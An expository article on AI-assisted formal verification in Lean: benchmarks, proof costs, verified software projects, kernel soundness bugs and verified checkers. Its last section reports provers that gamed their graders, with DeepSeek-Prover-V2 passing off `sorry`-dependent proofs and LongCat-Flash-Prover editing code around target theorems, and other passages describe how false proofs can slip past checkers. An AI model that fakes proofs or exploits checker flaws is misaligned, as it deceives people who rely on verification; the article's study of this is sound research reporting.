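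In the study by Klingner and colleagues, small models trained specifically for Lean did worse on unfamiliar material. Leanstral and two versions of Goedel-Prover-V2 did reasonably well on miniF2F, but on miniCTX, with 32 separate attempts, they trailed every general model by more than 20 percentage points. The researchers suspect that these models are overfitted to problems without surrounding definitions. The comparison may be unfair to Goedel-Prover-V2, whose developers designed it for a different prompt and report a score of 88 per cent on miniF2F.

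Models also differ in how well they use error messages. On miniCTX, Claude Opus 4.7 proved 86 per cent of the theorems by revising one proof and 64 per cent by making separate attempts. Gemini 3 Flash scored 24 points lower when revising than when making separate attempts. Each theorem counts for two percentage points and the researchers ran the revision test only once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

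### Long proofs that are hard to reuse

A proof can pass every check and still be of little use to anyone else. Pruning removed about 300,000 of the 500,000 lines in Math Inc.'s proof about sphere packing in 24 dimensions. The company also produced code for the eight-dimensional result, which a human-led team was already formalising. According to *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), the team found cleaning up the AI-written code more trouble than starting again, so it threw the code away and wrote its own, with help from AI.

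Training a model only on whether the kernel accepts its proofs does not reward shorter or more general ones. Lean's leaderboard does not measure whether code is readable or reusable. Agents that work separately also repeat one another's work. The Fermat proof contains about 533,000 small lemmas local to individual files, or 18 for each of its main theorems. It proves deep results such as Mazur's theorem only in the special cases it needs, which makes them less useful for other projects. Anthropic acknowledges that the code is not yet in a form Mathlib would accept.

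Avigad and colleagues think the Fermat code probably has little lasting value. Nobody seriously doubted the theorem, so they see a formal proof of it as valuable only for what people can do with it. They also argue that a poor formalisation of a known result is worse than none, because it could waste money and discourage better work. Their examples don't quite show this, since the sphere-packing team and Buzzard's Fermat project both continued. They accept that confirming a new result matters, as it did for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof.

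Their concern becomes more pressing at the scale some people now propose. Hales describes a project to formalise all known mathematics, whose founder asks people to imagine the next trillion lines of code, which would be 400,000 times the size of Mathlib.

Taylor reports that the quality of AI-written Lean code rose dramatically between February and November 2026. A colleague of Taylor's used AI to build a library meant for reuse, covering Banach lattices (a branch of analysis), and completed the core theory within two months. In AutoformBench, GPT-6 Astra's proofs were about 40 per cent shorter than the median for the same theorem, and 95 per cent of its code contributed to the final proof, so little of it was left over from abandoned attempts.

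### What a formal proof costs

The nine AutoformBench runs cost $125,606 in total, and 62 per cent of that went on failed attempts. Attempts at the 59 theorems that no model proved cost almost $30,000. Running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on the whole benchmark cost about $4,000, or $22 for each theorem it proved.

Axiom Math reports using six to eight million tokens and about two to three hours on each of the first three problems of the 2025 Putnam competition. Google DeepMind's agent cost a few hundred dollars per problem on open Erdős problems and reportedly solved nine of 353. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the total cost per solved problem was almost 40 times that amount.

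The Fermat project's six billion tokens would cost $150,000 at $25 per million, the output price that Klingner and colleagues list for Claude Opus 4.7. The real cost could be quite different, because Anthropic used an internal model and the agents also read a great deal of text. Buzzard's own project received £1 million for five years, but its aims are broader.

These amounts exclude the time of the people who prepare the statements. For AutoformBench, annotators with at least a doctorate wrote each statement and its definitions, and a second expert reviewed the result. The Fermat project needed only one line from a person, because Mathlib already defines everything in the statement. Taylor distinguishes two ways of working. A model can formalise a result with little help, to check quickly that it is correct, or a person can guide the definitions and statements, to explore how a proof or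 a field fits together.

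## What does it take to prove that real software meets its specification?

A mathematical theorem needs a statement and a proof. Verified software also needs a program, so a model has up to three tasks: writing the specification, writing the program, and proving that the program meets the specification. As with `withdraw`, the proof protects users only if a person writes the specification or at least reads it.

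### How an empty list passes for a sorted one

Suppose someone wants a function that sorts a list of numbers, and specifies only that the output must be in order. This function qualifies:

```
def badSort (_ : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem badSort_sorted (xs : List Nat) : (badSort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) := by
  simp [badSort]
```

`Pairwise (· ≤ ·)` requires each element to be less than or equal to every later one. An empty list has no elements to compare, so Lean accepts the proof.

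The obvious repairs don't work either. If the output must also be as long as the input, the function can return three zeros for [3, 1, 3]. If instead the input and output must contain the same numbers, it can return [1, 3] and lose a duplicate. The output has to contain each number exactly as many times as the input does, which Lean's library expresses with `Perm`, short for permutation:

```
def SortSpec (sort : List Nat → List Nat) : Prop :=
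  ∀ xs, (sort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ (sort xs).Perm xs
```

For numbers, only one list meets both conditions, so the specification determines the output. For bank transactions sorted by amount, a similar specification would allow two payments of 30 in either order. A bank that wants the earlier payment first has to add that condition. `SortSpec` also doesn't limit the running time. A function that tries every possible ordering would satisfy it, even though 20 different numbers have about 2.4 quintillion orderings.

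A specification can also be too strong. If a sorting specification used `<` in place of `≤`, no program could meet it, because no ordering of [2, 2] is strictly increasing.

### Scores for writing, programming and proving

Several benchmarks from 2025 test models on these tasks. VERINA, by Ye and colleagues, has 189 programming problems in Lean and scores each task separately. It grades specifications mainly with test cases. A good specification should accept the right output for an input and reject wrong ones, such as [] for [3, 1, 3]. CLEVER, by Thakur and colleagues, has 161 problems and is stricter, counting a model's specification only with a Lean proof that it is equivalent to a hidden reference specification. The vericoding benchmark, by Bursuc and colleagues, supplies 12,504 specifications in three languages, and models must write a program and proof for each.

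| Benchmark | What the model had to produce | Success in the first tests |
|---|---|---|
| VERINA | the program | 61.4% |
| VERINA | the specification | 51.0% |
| VERINA | the proof | 3.6% |
| CLEVER | all three | 1 problem out of 161 |
| Vericoding, Dafny | program and proof | 82% |
| Vericoding, Verus | program and proof | 44% |
| Vericoding, Lean | program and proof | 27% |

The VERINA figures are for OpenAI's o4-mini with one attempt per problem. In VeriBench, another early benchmark, a model must turn Python code into a Lean program with tests, theorems and proofs. *Can we secure AI with formal methods* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's Lean code compiled for only 12.5 per cent of the 113 tasks.

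Scores on CLEVER have since risen sharply from near zero. *Agentic Proving* tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on the benchmark. Given a correct reference specification, the agent wrote a program and proved it correct for 87.5 per cent of the problems. It completed the whole process, from description to proof, for 98.1 per cent of a smaller set that left out inconsistent problems. Because the two figures cover different sets of problems, they don't show that the whole process is easier than writing a program and proving it correct from a given specification.

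The specifications are harder to score. *Agentic Proving for Program Verification* rates 98.8 per cent of Claude's specifications as arguably valid, but only 81.3 per cent passed CLEVER's equivalence test, even on problems with a correct reference. A valid specification can fail the test because the description is ambiguous or because nobody finds the equivalence proof. However, whether a specification is "arguably valid" is a matter of judgement.

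*AI coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* gives a less optimistic picture. It charts models up to Claude Opus 4.7, from spring 2026, and puts the gap between passing tests and proving code correct at 75 to 95 per cent. Much of the difference from the CLEVER result may arise because an agent that can run Lean and revise its proof does far better than a model that can't. CLEVER's problems are also short exercises, so even a perfect score on them would be weak evidence that a model could prove a program with thousands of lines correct.

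### Why models did better in Dafny

Dafny's SMT solver finds most of the proof, so for a simple function a model may need to write only the program. In Lean it also has to write the proof, which can be much longer than the code. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) gives the example of CompCert, a C compiler verified in Rocq, whose proofs have eight times as many lines as the compiler.

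For harder programs, the user still has to give Dafny's solver loop invariants, intermediate assertions, and measures that show a loop will end. Dafny's developers therefore proposed dafny-annotator, a tool in which a language model suggests these hints and a search program tries them.

The three vericoding scores give only a rough comparison of the languages, because the benchmark has 7,141 specifications in Lean and 3,029 in Dafny. The later CLEVER results suggest that writing the proof in Lean is no longer much of an obstacle for small functions.

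### The verified compression program

De Moura's main example, a Lean version of zlib called lean-zip, is closer to real software. Its main theorem is that decompression undoes compression. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes describes an April 2026 attempt to break lean-zip.

The attacker was a Claude agent. kirancodes first removed the theorems and documentation from the code, so that the agent wouldn't learn that someone had verified it and give up. The agent ran 16 fuzzers over about 19 hours, for a total of 105.8 million test runs, using tools that detect memory errors. It also wrote 48 attack files based on known weaknesses in the original zlib. It found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but it found two bugs.

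The first bug lets an attacker crash the program. A ZIP file has a header that gives the size of the compressed data, and lean-zip tried to allocate that much memory without checking the number against the size of the file. A 156-byte file whose header gives a size of several exabytes makes the program run out of memory. `unzip` checks the number first. The theorems proved about lean-zip covered compression and decompression, but not the code that reads archives.

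The second bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store n bytes, the runtime allocates 24 + n, because the array needs a 24-byte header. The sum has to fit in 64 bits, so it wraps around to 0 at 2^64. If a ZIP file claims a size of 2^64 − 1, the calculation is:

```
24 + (2^64 - 1) = 2^64 + 23, which wraps around to 23
```

The runtime allocates 23 bytes, fewer than the header alone needs, and then copies the file's data past the end of that space. Attackers can sometimes use such a heap overflow to take control of a program. kirancodes writes that the bug affects every Lean 4 program that allocates a byte array, but it is dangerous only where an outsider can make the program request an enormous array. A fix was already under way when the post appeared.

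Neither bug contradicts the theorem. Both attacks exploit the same unchecked number, so a proof that lean-zip never tries to read more data than the file contains would have prevented them. The runtime would still have had its bug, but this ZIP file could not have triggered it.

kirancodes calls the stripped code "purely the verified code", which isn't right, because it included the archive reader. But someone who opens a malicious ZIP file won't care which part of the program had theorems. CompCert has a similar history. When researchers tested it with random C programs in 2011, they found bugs in its unverified front end and none in its verified optimisation passes.

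### From fuzz tests to theorems

One way to catch bugs in the runtime and compiler is to prove theorems about the finished machine code, which contains whatever the compiler and libraries put there. Anthropic and the company Theorem did this in their October 2026 project on 123 open-source libraries.

The libraries all belong to OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing project for open-source software. Each has one or more small test programs, or entry points, which look roughly like this in C:

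```
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    parse_document(data, size);
    return 0;
}
```

A fuzzer calls a function, known as a fuzz-test entry point, with millions of different inputs and looks for crashes. Claude proved a theorem about every input up to 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so no fuzzer could try them all. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the theorems state that the program exits normally, without a crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion.

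Using existing tests avoids much of the work of writing specifications. The libraries' developers had already chosen which functions to call, and "it doesn't crash" means the same for an image decoder as for an XML parser. But "it doesn't crash" is a weak specification. If `parse_document` ignored its input and returned at once, the theorem would still hold, just as `badSort` produces a list in order. The theorem also doesn't cover functions that the test never calls. It does rule out a class of errors that attackers often exploit in C programs.

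Claude wrote the proofs in Rocq. They are about programs compiled for RISC-V, an open processor design, so they need a mathematical model of the machine. The model's state consists of the processor's registers and memory, and each instruction is a rule for getting from one state to the next. For example, an instruction that adds 1 to a register changes that register and advances the processor to the next instruction. The project also had to model the parts of Linux that the programs use. Because the theorem is about the compiler's output, it relies on these models being correct but not on the compiler being correct.

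The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to both OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) and Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). That is about 750,000 lines per entry point. OpenNET also reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a program with 18,000 machine instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. The human-written proof of seL4 has more than twenty lines per line of C. Since a line of C usually becomes several instructions, the new proofs are longer for the same amount of code.

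A proof about machine code may also need more upkeep than one about source code, because a new version of the compiler can change thousands of instructions even when the source code stays the same.

### Bugs that the proof attempts exposed

Trying to prove that a program never crashes can reveal a bug, because the proof can't be completed if the program sometimes crashes. Suppose a parser reads the byte after a backslash. The proof must show that this byte exists. If the backslash can come last, the proof fails, and an input that ends with a backslash will crash the parser.

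OpenNET reports that Claude found hundreds of errors that years of fuzzing had missed, and wrote fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used XML parser. Where Claude fixed a library before proving the theorem, the theorem covers only the fixed version, so it doesn't help people who still run the old one.

The project also included two stronger kinds of specification. Claude proved that the zlib code in the Linux kernel follows RFC 1950, the published description of the zlib format. A function that did nothing would not meet this specification. Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of Python in Rust, and proved in Verus that it follows the behaviour of CPython, the standard interpreter.

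Software that has been proved correct still needs tests. The proof for the interpreter compares it with a formal description of Python, and that description could be wrong. The researchers therefore ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs in both interpreters. The results agreed 99.95 per cent of the time and differed on about 850 programs. According to OpenNET, these were known edge cases.

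The crash proofs cover only single-threaded programs, and they don't account for libraries loaded while the program runs or for faulty hardware. Most computers don't use RISC-V processors, and a version of the same library for an Intel chip has different machine code, so the proof doesn't directly apply to it.

### Signal and x86

*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof of a theorem about a whole 64-bit Linux program, including the standard C library built into it. The program runs on x86 processors, which most servers and many PCs use. The security companies Zellic and V12 produced the proof by combining AI models with expert guidance, and Leip believes it is the first published proof of its kind. The x86 instruction set is much harder to model than RISC-V, but one model of it can be used to verify programs from many languages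 and compilers.

Google DeepMind used Lean to prove much stronger properties of Signal, the encrypted messaging protocol. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, worked on `libsignal`, the protocol's reference implementation, as compiled for AArch64, the 64-bit ARM design found in most phones. Their system divides the work in a way that protects the specification:

1. An agent writes the specification in Lean with guidance from people, who approve the result.
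2. A formal model of AArch64 defines what each machine instruction does.
3. A team of agents looks for proofs without human help.
4. The system accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel checks it against the approved specification.

The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. People have to trust the specifications and the processor model, which come to about 26,000 lines, or one for every 250 lines of proof. That is much less to read, but it would still fill a book of about 500 pages.

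Chaudhuri and colleagues proved four properties that Signal's users rely on: authentication, secrecy of the initial key exchange, forward secrecy and post-compromise security. Forward secrecy means that someone who steals today's keys can't read earlier messages. Post-compromise security means that a conversation can become private again after a theft. A proof that Signal never crashes would not be very reassuring, because the same could be proved of an app that sent every message unencrypted. They describe their proofs as the first to connect such guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used cryptographic protocol implementation.

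Security proofs of this kind also depend on assumptions about attackers and cryptography. The project includes both symbolic and computational proofs. Symbolic proofs usually assume that nobody can decrypt a message without the key. Computational proofs are more realistic because they consider attackers who try to break the encryption with limited computation, but they still assume that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve.

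### Lean in production

Developers can also translate a program's source code into Lean and prove theorems about the translation. *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes how Microsoft does this for SymCrypt, its cryptographic library. The Aeneas tool translates the Rust code into a Lean model. The researchers separately turn the published standard for the algorithm into a formal specification, then prove, with help from AI agents, that the model meets it. Cryptography suits this method because its standards are already precise. De Moura's Signal Shot, a public project to verify Signal, also uses Aeneas. Source-level proofs are easier to relate to the code programmers work on, but anyone relying on them has to trust the translation and the Rust compiler.

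Amazon's developers took a different approach with Cedar, a language for rules about who may do what in an application. Amazon also uses Cedar to restrict AI agents. The developers wrote Cedar twice, once as a simple model in Lean, about which they prove theorems, and once as the fast Rust program that customers use.

One of the theorems is that a rule forbidding an action always overrides a rule permitting it. Alone, this is as weak a specification as "the output is in order", because a system that refused every request would satisfy it. Cedar's developers therefore also prove that the model allows a request exactly when at least one rule permits it and none forbids it.

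No proof connects the Lean model to the Rust program. The developers generate large numbers of random rules and requests, run both versions and compare the answers. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen et al., 2024) reports that the proofs exposed four bugs, all in the part that checks rules for mistakes before use. Random testing found 21 more in various parts of the system. The tests covered more of the code, so these counts don't show that testing is the better method. Without the tests, though, the Rust program could have differed from the verified model in ways that no theorem would reveal.

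### What is left for people to do

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected AI to make formal verification cheap enough for ordinary software. The projects of 2026 support this for the proofs themselves, and one of them also shows in some detail what a person still contributed. According to Lean, Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore verified the borrow checker of Move, a language for financial contracts that run on blockchains. A borrow checker is the part of a compiler that prevents a program from using data in conflicting ways, such as changing a value while something else is reading it.

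Sergey produced 39,000 lines of Lean in 27 working days with Claude's help. The work would have taken an estimated five to six months without AI, so if the estimate is right, AI made it four or five times faster. Claude repaired broken proofs, applied successful methods to similar cases, and handled routine cases. Sergey had to find the new proof strategies, and function calls alone took two days. The models were Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, so newer ones might need less help.

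As proofs become easier to produce, more of the remaining work is deciding what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss an experiment by Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic. Cherny had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise Anthropic's software for building agents, mostly in Lean, and got 16 sets of corrections from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus consider this a very good way to find bugs, but they do not think it settles whether the code is correct. The theorems are about the model's formal version of the code, which may leave something out.

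A flawed formal version of a program can still help find bugs, because a programmer can confirm each one by running the real program. Keles (2026) similarly argues in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that anyone can check a bug report, since it claims only that one bad case exists. But a correctness theorem covers every case, so a single mistake in the definitions or the machine model can undermine it. Keles prefers proofs about machine code because they involve fewer such definitions, but points out that the models of the processor and Linux still need checking.

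Keles wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the properties they have proved. Readers used to assume that a verified compiler or operating system had a demanding specification, because the proof took years and the researchers' reputations depended on it. Now that a model can produce a proof in days, readers can no longer infer much about the specification from the effort. Keles also expects proofs to be less useful in the parts of a program closest to its users. Developers can describe a database's precise job in Lean, but they have no formula for whether a screen is pleasant to use.

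## Can a false proof get past the checker?

In July 2026 Lean's kernel accepted a false proof, and so did a separately written checker. Lean's developers fixed the kernel within days, but the episode raised doubts about every other proof the kernel had accepted. How far an accepted proof can be trusted depends on which checks people have run on it. In Xena, Buzzard says he thinks it is too simple to conclude either that Lean-checked papers are definitely correct or that the checks mean little because Lean had a soundness bug and models will cheat.

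### Where a false result could get in

The kernel is only part of the trusted base. A false result could get in at five layers:

| Layer | What could go wrong | What guards against it |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholders and axioms | The proof relies on `sorry` or on a false axiom | `#print axioms` |
| Code that runs while Lean compiles the file | The code adds a theorem that the kernel never checked, or changes what the statement means | Rechecking the proof outside the reach of that code |
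| Compiled evaluation | Compiled code gives a different answer from the logical definition | `#print axioms`, which lists an extra axiom |
| The kernel's implementation | A programming mistake lets the kernel accept an invalid proof | Independent checkers, preferably verified ones |
| The logic | Lean's rules themselves allow a contradiction | A mathematical proof that the rules are consistent |

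The second layer exists because tactics are programs. A Lean file can define new ones, and Lean runs them while compiling the file. Such code can do anything on the user's computer, so Buzzard opened Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a sandbox, a closed-off environment, in case the code deleted his files. Code can also add a theorem without sending it to the kernel. The tool `lean4checker` catches simple tricks of this kind by running the stored proofs through the kernel again. But it doesn't check the format of the stored files, which a determined attacker could corrupt.

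For any proof that might be malicious, The Lean Language Reference now recommends a stricter tool called comparator. It works in four steps:

1. The user writes the theorem's statement in a trusted file, with `sorry` in place of the proof.
2. Comparator compiles the submitted proof in a sandbox and exports it as data.
3. Outside the sandbox, it confirms that the submitted theorem matches the trusted statement and uses only permitted axioms.
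4. The kernel checks the exported proof, and an independent checker can check it too.

A sample configuration on Reservoir, Lean's package index, permits only the three standard axioms but leaves the independent checker off. Even with that checker on, users have to trust the sandbox, comparator and Lean's logic. They also have to trust that the checkers don't all share a bug and that the formal statement matches the intended claim.

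### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

Take a positive whole number. If it is even, halve it, and if it is odd, multiply it by 3 and add 1. Starting from 6, this gives 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The Collatz conjecture is that every starting number eventually leads to 1.

On July 25 Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, written with AI assistance, that the conjecture is false. It contained no `sorry`, and the kernel accepted it. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of falsehood (`False` in Lean). Any statement follows from `False`, so the "disproof" was not evidence about the conjecture, and the same bug could have been used to "prove" it.

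*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces the error to nested inductive types, in which the type being defined appears inside another type, as when a tree contains a list of smaller trees. The kernel failed to check one part of certain definitions of this kind. The elaborator does check that part, so ordinary definitions could not trigger the bug. It took special code that sent the definition straight to the kernel. The developers pushed a fix one hour after Gopinathan's report.

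The independent checker was nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. It checked the part that the kernel skipped, but Kumar's proof got past a week-old version that had an unrelated bug. Jeremy Chen had already reported that bug, and the current version no longer had it.

An invalid proof that one checker accepts will usually fail in another. In this case, Lean's kernel did not check one part of the proof, so that part could contain anything, including something that the old version of nanoda wrongly accepted. Comparator did not protect against this, according to The Lean Language Reference's release note *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)*, which advises people who check untrusted proofs to update nanoda as well as Lean.

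Kumar believes the timing of the two bugs was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, suggested instead that models had become good enough to find such bugs.

### The bug hunts

Other discoveries that summer fit Breitner's explanation. On July 22, three days before Kumar published his proof, Lean's developers released a fix for a different kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)*, malicious code could exploit the bug only when running in the same process as the kernel. Comparator runs the two in separate processes, so the bug did not affect it.

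After the Collatz case, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped Lean's developers search the kernel with an AI specialised in cybersecurity. They found more programming mistakes and fixed them in six code changes. Nanoda caught all of these errors. Rocq had similar problems, and people working with Claude found seven bugs in its kernel.

The history of Lean's kernel suggests where to look for such bugs. Carneiro (2024) notes in *Lean4Lean* that nobody reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel during its entire release history. For Lean 4, the developers added fast arithmetic on large numbers, nested inductive types and built-in projections, which read one field of a structure, and some soundness bugs came in with these features. Kumar's proof exploited bugs in the handling of two of them, nested inductive types in Lean's kernel and projections in nanoda. Lean 3's record may also be clean partly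 because nobody had today's models to search its kernel for bugs.

### A contradiction from compiled code

In September the security company Trail of Bits published a short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that received Lean's blue check marks. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, Ilunga (2026) explains that the company found the underlying bug while using GPT-5.6 to review code.

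The bug was in a function that extracts part of a string. For certain inputs, the function's logical definition gives the empty string, but the compiled version returned the whole original string. A user could therefore prove from the definition that the result was empty, and prove by running the compiled code that it was not. Any statement, true or false, can be proved from that contradiction.

This was not a kernel flaw. The second half of the argument used compiled evaluation, so `#print axioms` lists an extra axiom, and comparator rejects the proof unless the user has permitted that axiom.

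The bug affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. The developers merged a fix for the related memory problem about three hours after the report and corrected the remaining mismatch five days later.

### Are stored proofs worth their cost?

Lawrence Paulson, who began Isabelle, drew a broader lesson from the Collatz case in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026). He argues that stored proofs take up a great deal of memory and that Milner's protected theorem type makes them unnecessary. Defenders of stored proofs say that a second program can recheck them, but Paulson knew of no case in which a second checker had caught a soundness error that got past a kernel. In the Collatz case, nanoda accepted the false proof too.

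Paulson also thinks that systems such as Lean and Rocq put too much in the kernel. Their kernels have built-in rules for inductive types and recursion, so a mistake in that code can make a false statement provable. Isabelle/HOL constructs these features outside the kernel from a few basic principles, so a mistake in the construction can't produce a false theorem. This is laborious, but Paulson borrows Bertrand Russell's remark that postulating what we want has "the advantages of theft over honest toil". He doesn't claim that Isabelle is free of soundness bugs. For people who care most about soundness, he recommends HOL Light, HOL4 or Candle, a verified version of HOL Light.

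De Moura's postmortem, which appeared two days later, makes a case for stored proofs, though it doesn't mention Paulson. Some people had suggested restricting the code that can run while Lean compiles a file. De Moura replies that an attacker could get around this by writing the stored files directly or changing the computer's memory. The kernel therefore has to reject bad proofs by itself, in its own process. Stored proofs make that possible, because one program can pass them to another. If a system keeps no proofs, its theorems exist only in the memory of the program that runs the user's code, and they can't be rechecked once malicious code has corrupted that memory.

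The bug hunt also gave Paulson the kind of example he was missing, since nanoda caught all the errors that Selsam's search found in the kernel. This shows that two separately written checkers often have different bugs. Researchers were looking for those errors, though, so this isn't a case of a second checker exposing a false theorem that people had relied on.

Paulson's complaint about the size of the kernel is harder to answer, because the Collatz bug was in one of the features he would move out of the kernel. Breitner has since built a tool that constructs any inductive type Lean allows from five basic ones, so in principle Lean could do the same. But the rules for computing with a constructed type would become equations with proofs, which Lean could no longer apply automatically when comparing two types. Users would then need more conversions like the one for `Vector Nat (0 + n)`. Paulson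 says he doesn't fully understand why dependent type theories build so much into the kernel, and this is part of the reason. Lean's developers are now working on simpler kernels.

### Checkers with their own proofs

In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) argues that the real fix is a verified checker, one proven never to accept a false statement. He first tried a checker that would justify each of its steps in a simple system for set theory. It could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but he abandoned it because it was too slow for practical use.

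His next attempt was con-leche, a checker that Claude wrote in Lean and proved consistent under Breitner's close supervision. De Moura explains that "consistent" here means everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. A model interprets each type as a set and each value as an element of that set. The type of natural numbers becomes the set {0, 1, 2, …}. A true proposition such as 2 + 2 = 4 becomes a set with one element, and a false one such as 2 + 2 = 5 becomes the empty set. If con-leche accepts a proof of a proposition, the proof has to be an element of the corresponding set. The empty set has no elements, so con-leche can't accept a proof of 2 + 2 = 5.

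This theorem rules out programming mistakes in con-leche's checking algorithm, but it assumes that the set theory behind the model is consistent. An assumption like this is unavoidable, because Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency. The theorem also depends on the official kernel, which checked its proof, but a bug in that kernel would matter only if the proof happened to exploit it.

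Con-leche runs as a compiled program, so a fault in Lean's compiler or runtime could still make it accept a bad proof. The heap overflow that kirancodes reported was in that runtime. Breitner therefore had an AI translate con-leche into Rust and used Aeneas to prove that the translation follows the same algorithm. The Rust version, con-ron, uses a different compiler and runtime. A compiler fault is very unlikely to affect both versions, so checking a proof with both protects well against such faults. Users still have to trust Aeneas and the program that exports proofs from Lean.

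| Checker | Language | Proof of correctness | In July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | C++ | No | Had the Collatz bug |
| nanoda | Rust | No | An old version had an unrelated bug |
| lean4lean | Lean | In progress | Had the same bug as the kernel |
| con-leche | Lean | Yes | Did not exist |
| con-ron | Rust | Yes, through con-leche | Did not exist |

Verification need not make checking slower. On Mathlib, con-leche executes 31 per cent fewer instructions than the official kernel. The older lean4lean was 20 to 50 per cent slower than the official kernel when Carneiro tested it in 2024.

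Carneiro's project aims to verify lean4lean together with a full formal account of Lean's type theory. He had earlier proved on paper that a term's type is essentially unique, in that any two types it has are equal by computation. While formalising the theory, he found an error in a supporting lemma, so the result is now only a conjecture. Lean's consistency can be proved without it, but the proof that the checker is correct needs some form of it.

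As of August 2026, the consistency proof for lean4lean did not cover inductive types. The checker's handling of these types is copied from the official kernel, so it shared the Collatz bug. De Moura writes that completing this part of the verification would have exposed the bug. In October he expected the whole verification to be finished within a few months. By December 3 Breitner had heard rumours that an AI had completed the theory, but nobody had published it. Because lean4lean follows the official kernel closely, a finished proof would also be good evidence about the official kernel.

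Lean 4.35.0, from October, includes a command, `lake check`, that exports a project and rechecks it in a sandbox. By default, it uses only the official kernel. With `--paranoid`, it also runs the other four checkers in the table, plus a version of the official kernel that stops if it detects corrupted memory. Agreement among them is strong evidence, but they are not fully independent, since lean4lean is partly a copy of the official kernel and con-ron is a translation of con-leche. In November, people used con-leche to check a machine-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

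### How much does Lean's logic assume?

A perfect checker would still be useless if Lean's rules contradicted one another. Mathematicians can't rule this out absolutely, but they can compare Lean with ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Lean's logic is equiconsistent with ZFC plus infinitely many inaccessible cardinals, so if either contains a contradiction, the other does too.

An inaccessible cardinal is an infinite size too large to reach from smaller sets by the usual operations, such as forming the set of all subsets. Lean needs these sizes for its universes, each of which must be much larger than the one before. Any single proof mentions only finitely many universes, so Carneiro assumes n inaccessible cardinals for every finite n, which is slightly weaker than a single axiom that there are infinitely many.

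Two consistent systems can still prove different theorems. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) shows that Lean and ZFC extended with inaccessible cardinals prove the same statements about natural numbers and sets of natural numbers. Such statements include the Collatz conjecture and Fermat's Last Theorem. A mathematician who accepts ZFC but not inaccessible cardinals could still object to a Lean proof that really needed them.

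These comparisons are about the logic as written on paper. In 2024 Carneiro warned that his original consistency proof no longer applied directly to Lean 4, because nested inductive types and one other new feature had changed the theory. The proof for con-leche largely solves this problem, because it covers everything con-leche accepts.

### Do models cheat without being told to?

Lean's developers worried that an AI agent with a hard theorem to prove might look for a bug in Lean instead of a proof. In December 2026, Breitner wrote that he had never seen an agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless explicitly asked to. He had seen only "publicity stunts" that made an agent look sneaky. A year earlier, Rute (2025) told other Lean users that AI had so far rarely exploited Lean's quirks.

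At least two provers learned in training to produce fake proofs. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025) reported that a small version of the model solved 13 PutnamBench problems that the version almost 100 times larger could not, and presented this as "skill discovery" through reinforcement learning. *LeanTree* (2025) then pointed out that some of DeepSeek's published proofs used a tactic that searches the library for suggestions. This tactic counts as a `sorry` in a finished proof.

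Lean should have given a warning. But Ammanamanchi and colleagues explain that, in the version DeepSeek used, a second error in the same proof could make Lean drop the theorem before it reached the kernel, without giving that warning. DeepSeek's test program treated the missing warning as success. A revised version of the paper corrected the results, according to *Prover Agent* (2025).

Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, checked how often this still happens. Using a later version of Lean, they ran `#print axioms` on every proof that three small provers got past the compiler. With 128 attempts per problem, DeepSeek's small model appeared to solve 18 Putnam problems, but eight of the proofs depended on `sorryAx`. When a search program guided the same model, it appeared to solve 44, but 19 of those proofs were fake. Goedel-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover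 produced no such proofs, and DeepSeek's model produced none on the three other benchmarks.

Another case came to light during training. Wang, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LongCat-Flash-Prover*, noticed that their model's success rate shot up after about 80 training steps. Their grader confirmed that the proof compiled and that the target theorem was unchanged, but it let the model edit everything around the theorem. The model had learned to cheat by adding its own commands and definitions there. The researchers wrote a stricter grader and resumed training from step 80. They then tested the cheating model and the retrained one on 1,024 training problems:

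| Test | Passed by the cheating model | Passed by the retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| The proof compiles | 1,003 (97.9%) | 715 (69.8%) |
| The target theorem is also unchanged | 999 (97.6%) | 702 (68.6%) |
| The surrounding code also contains no known tricks | 286 (27.9%) | 499 (48.7%) |

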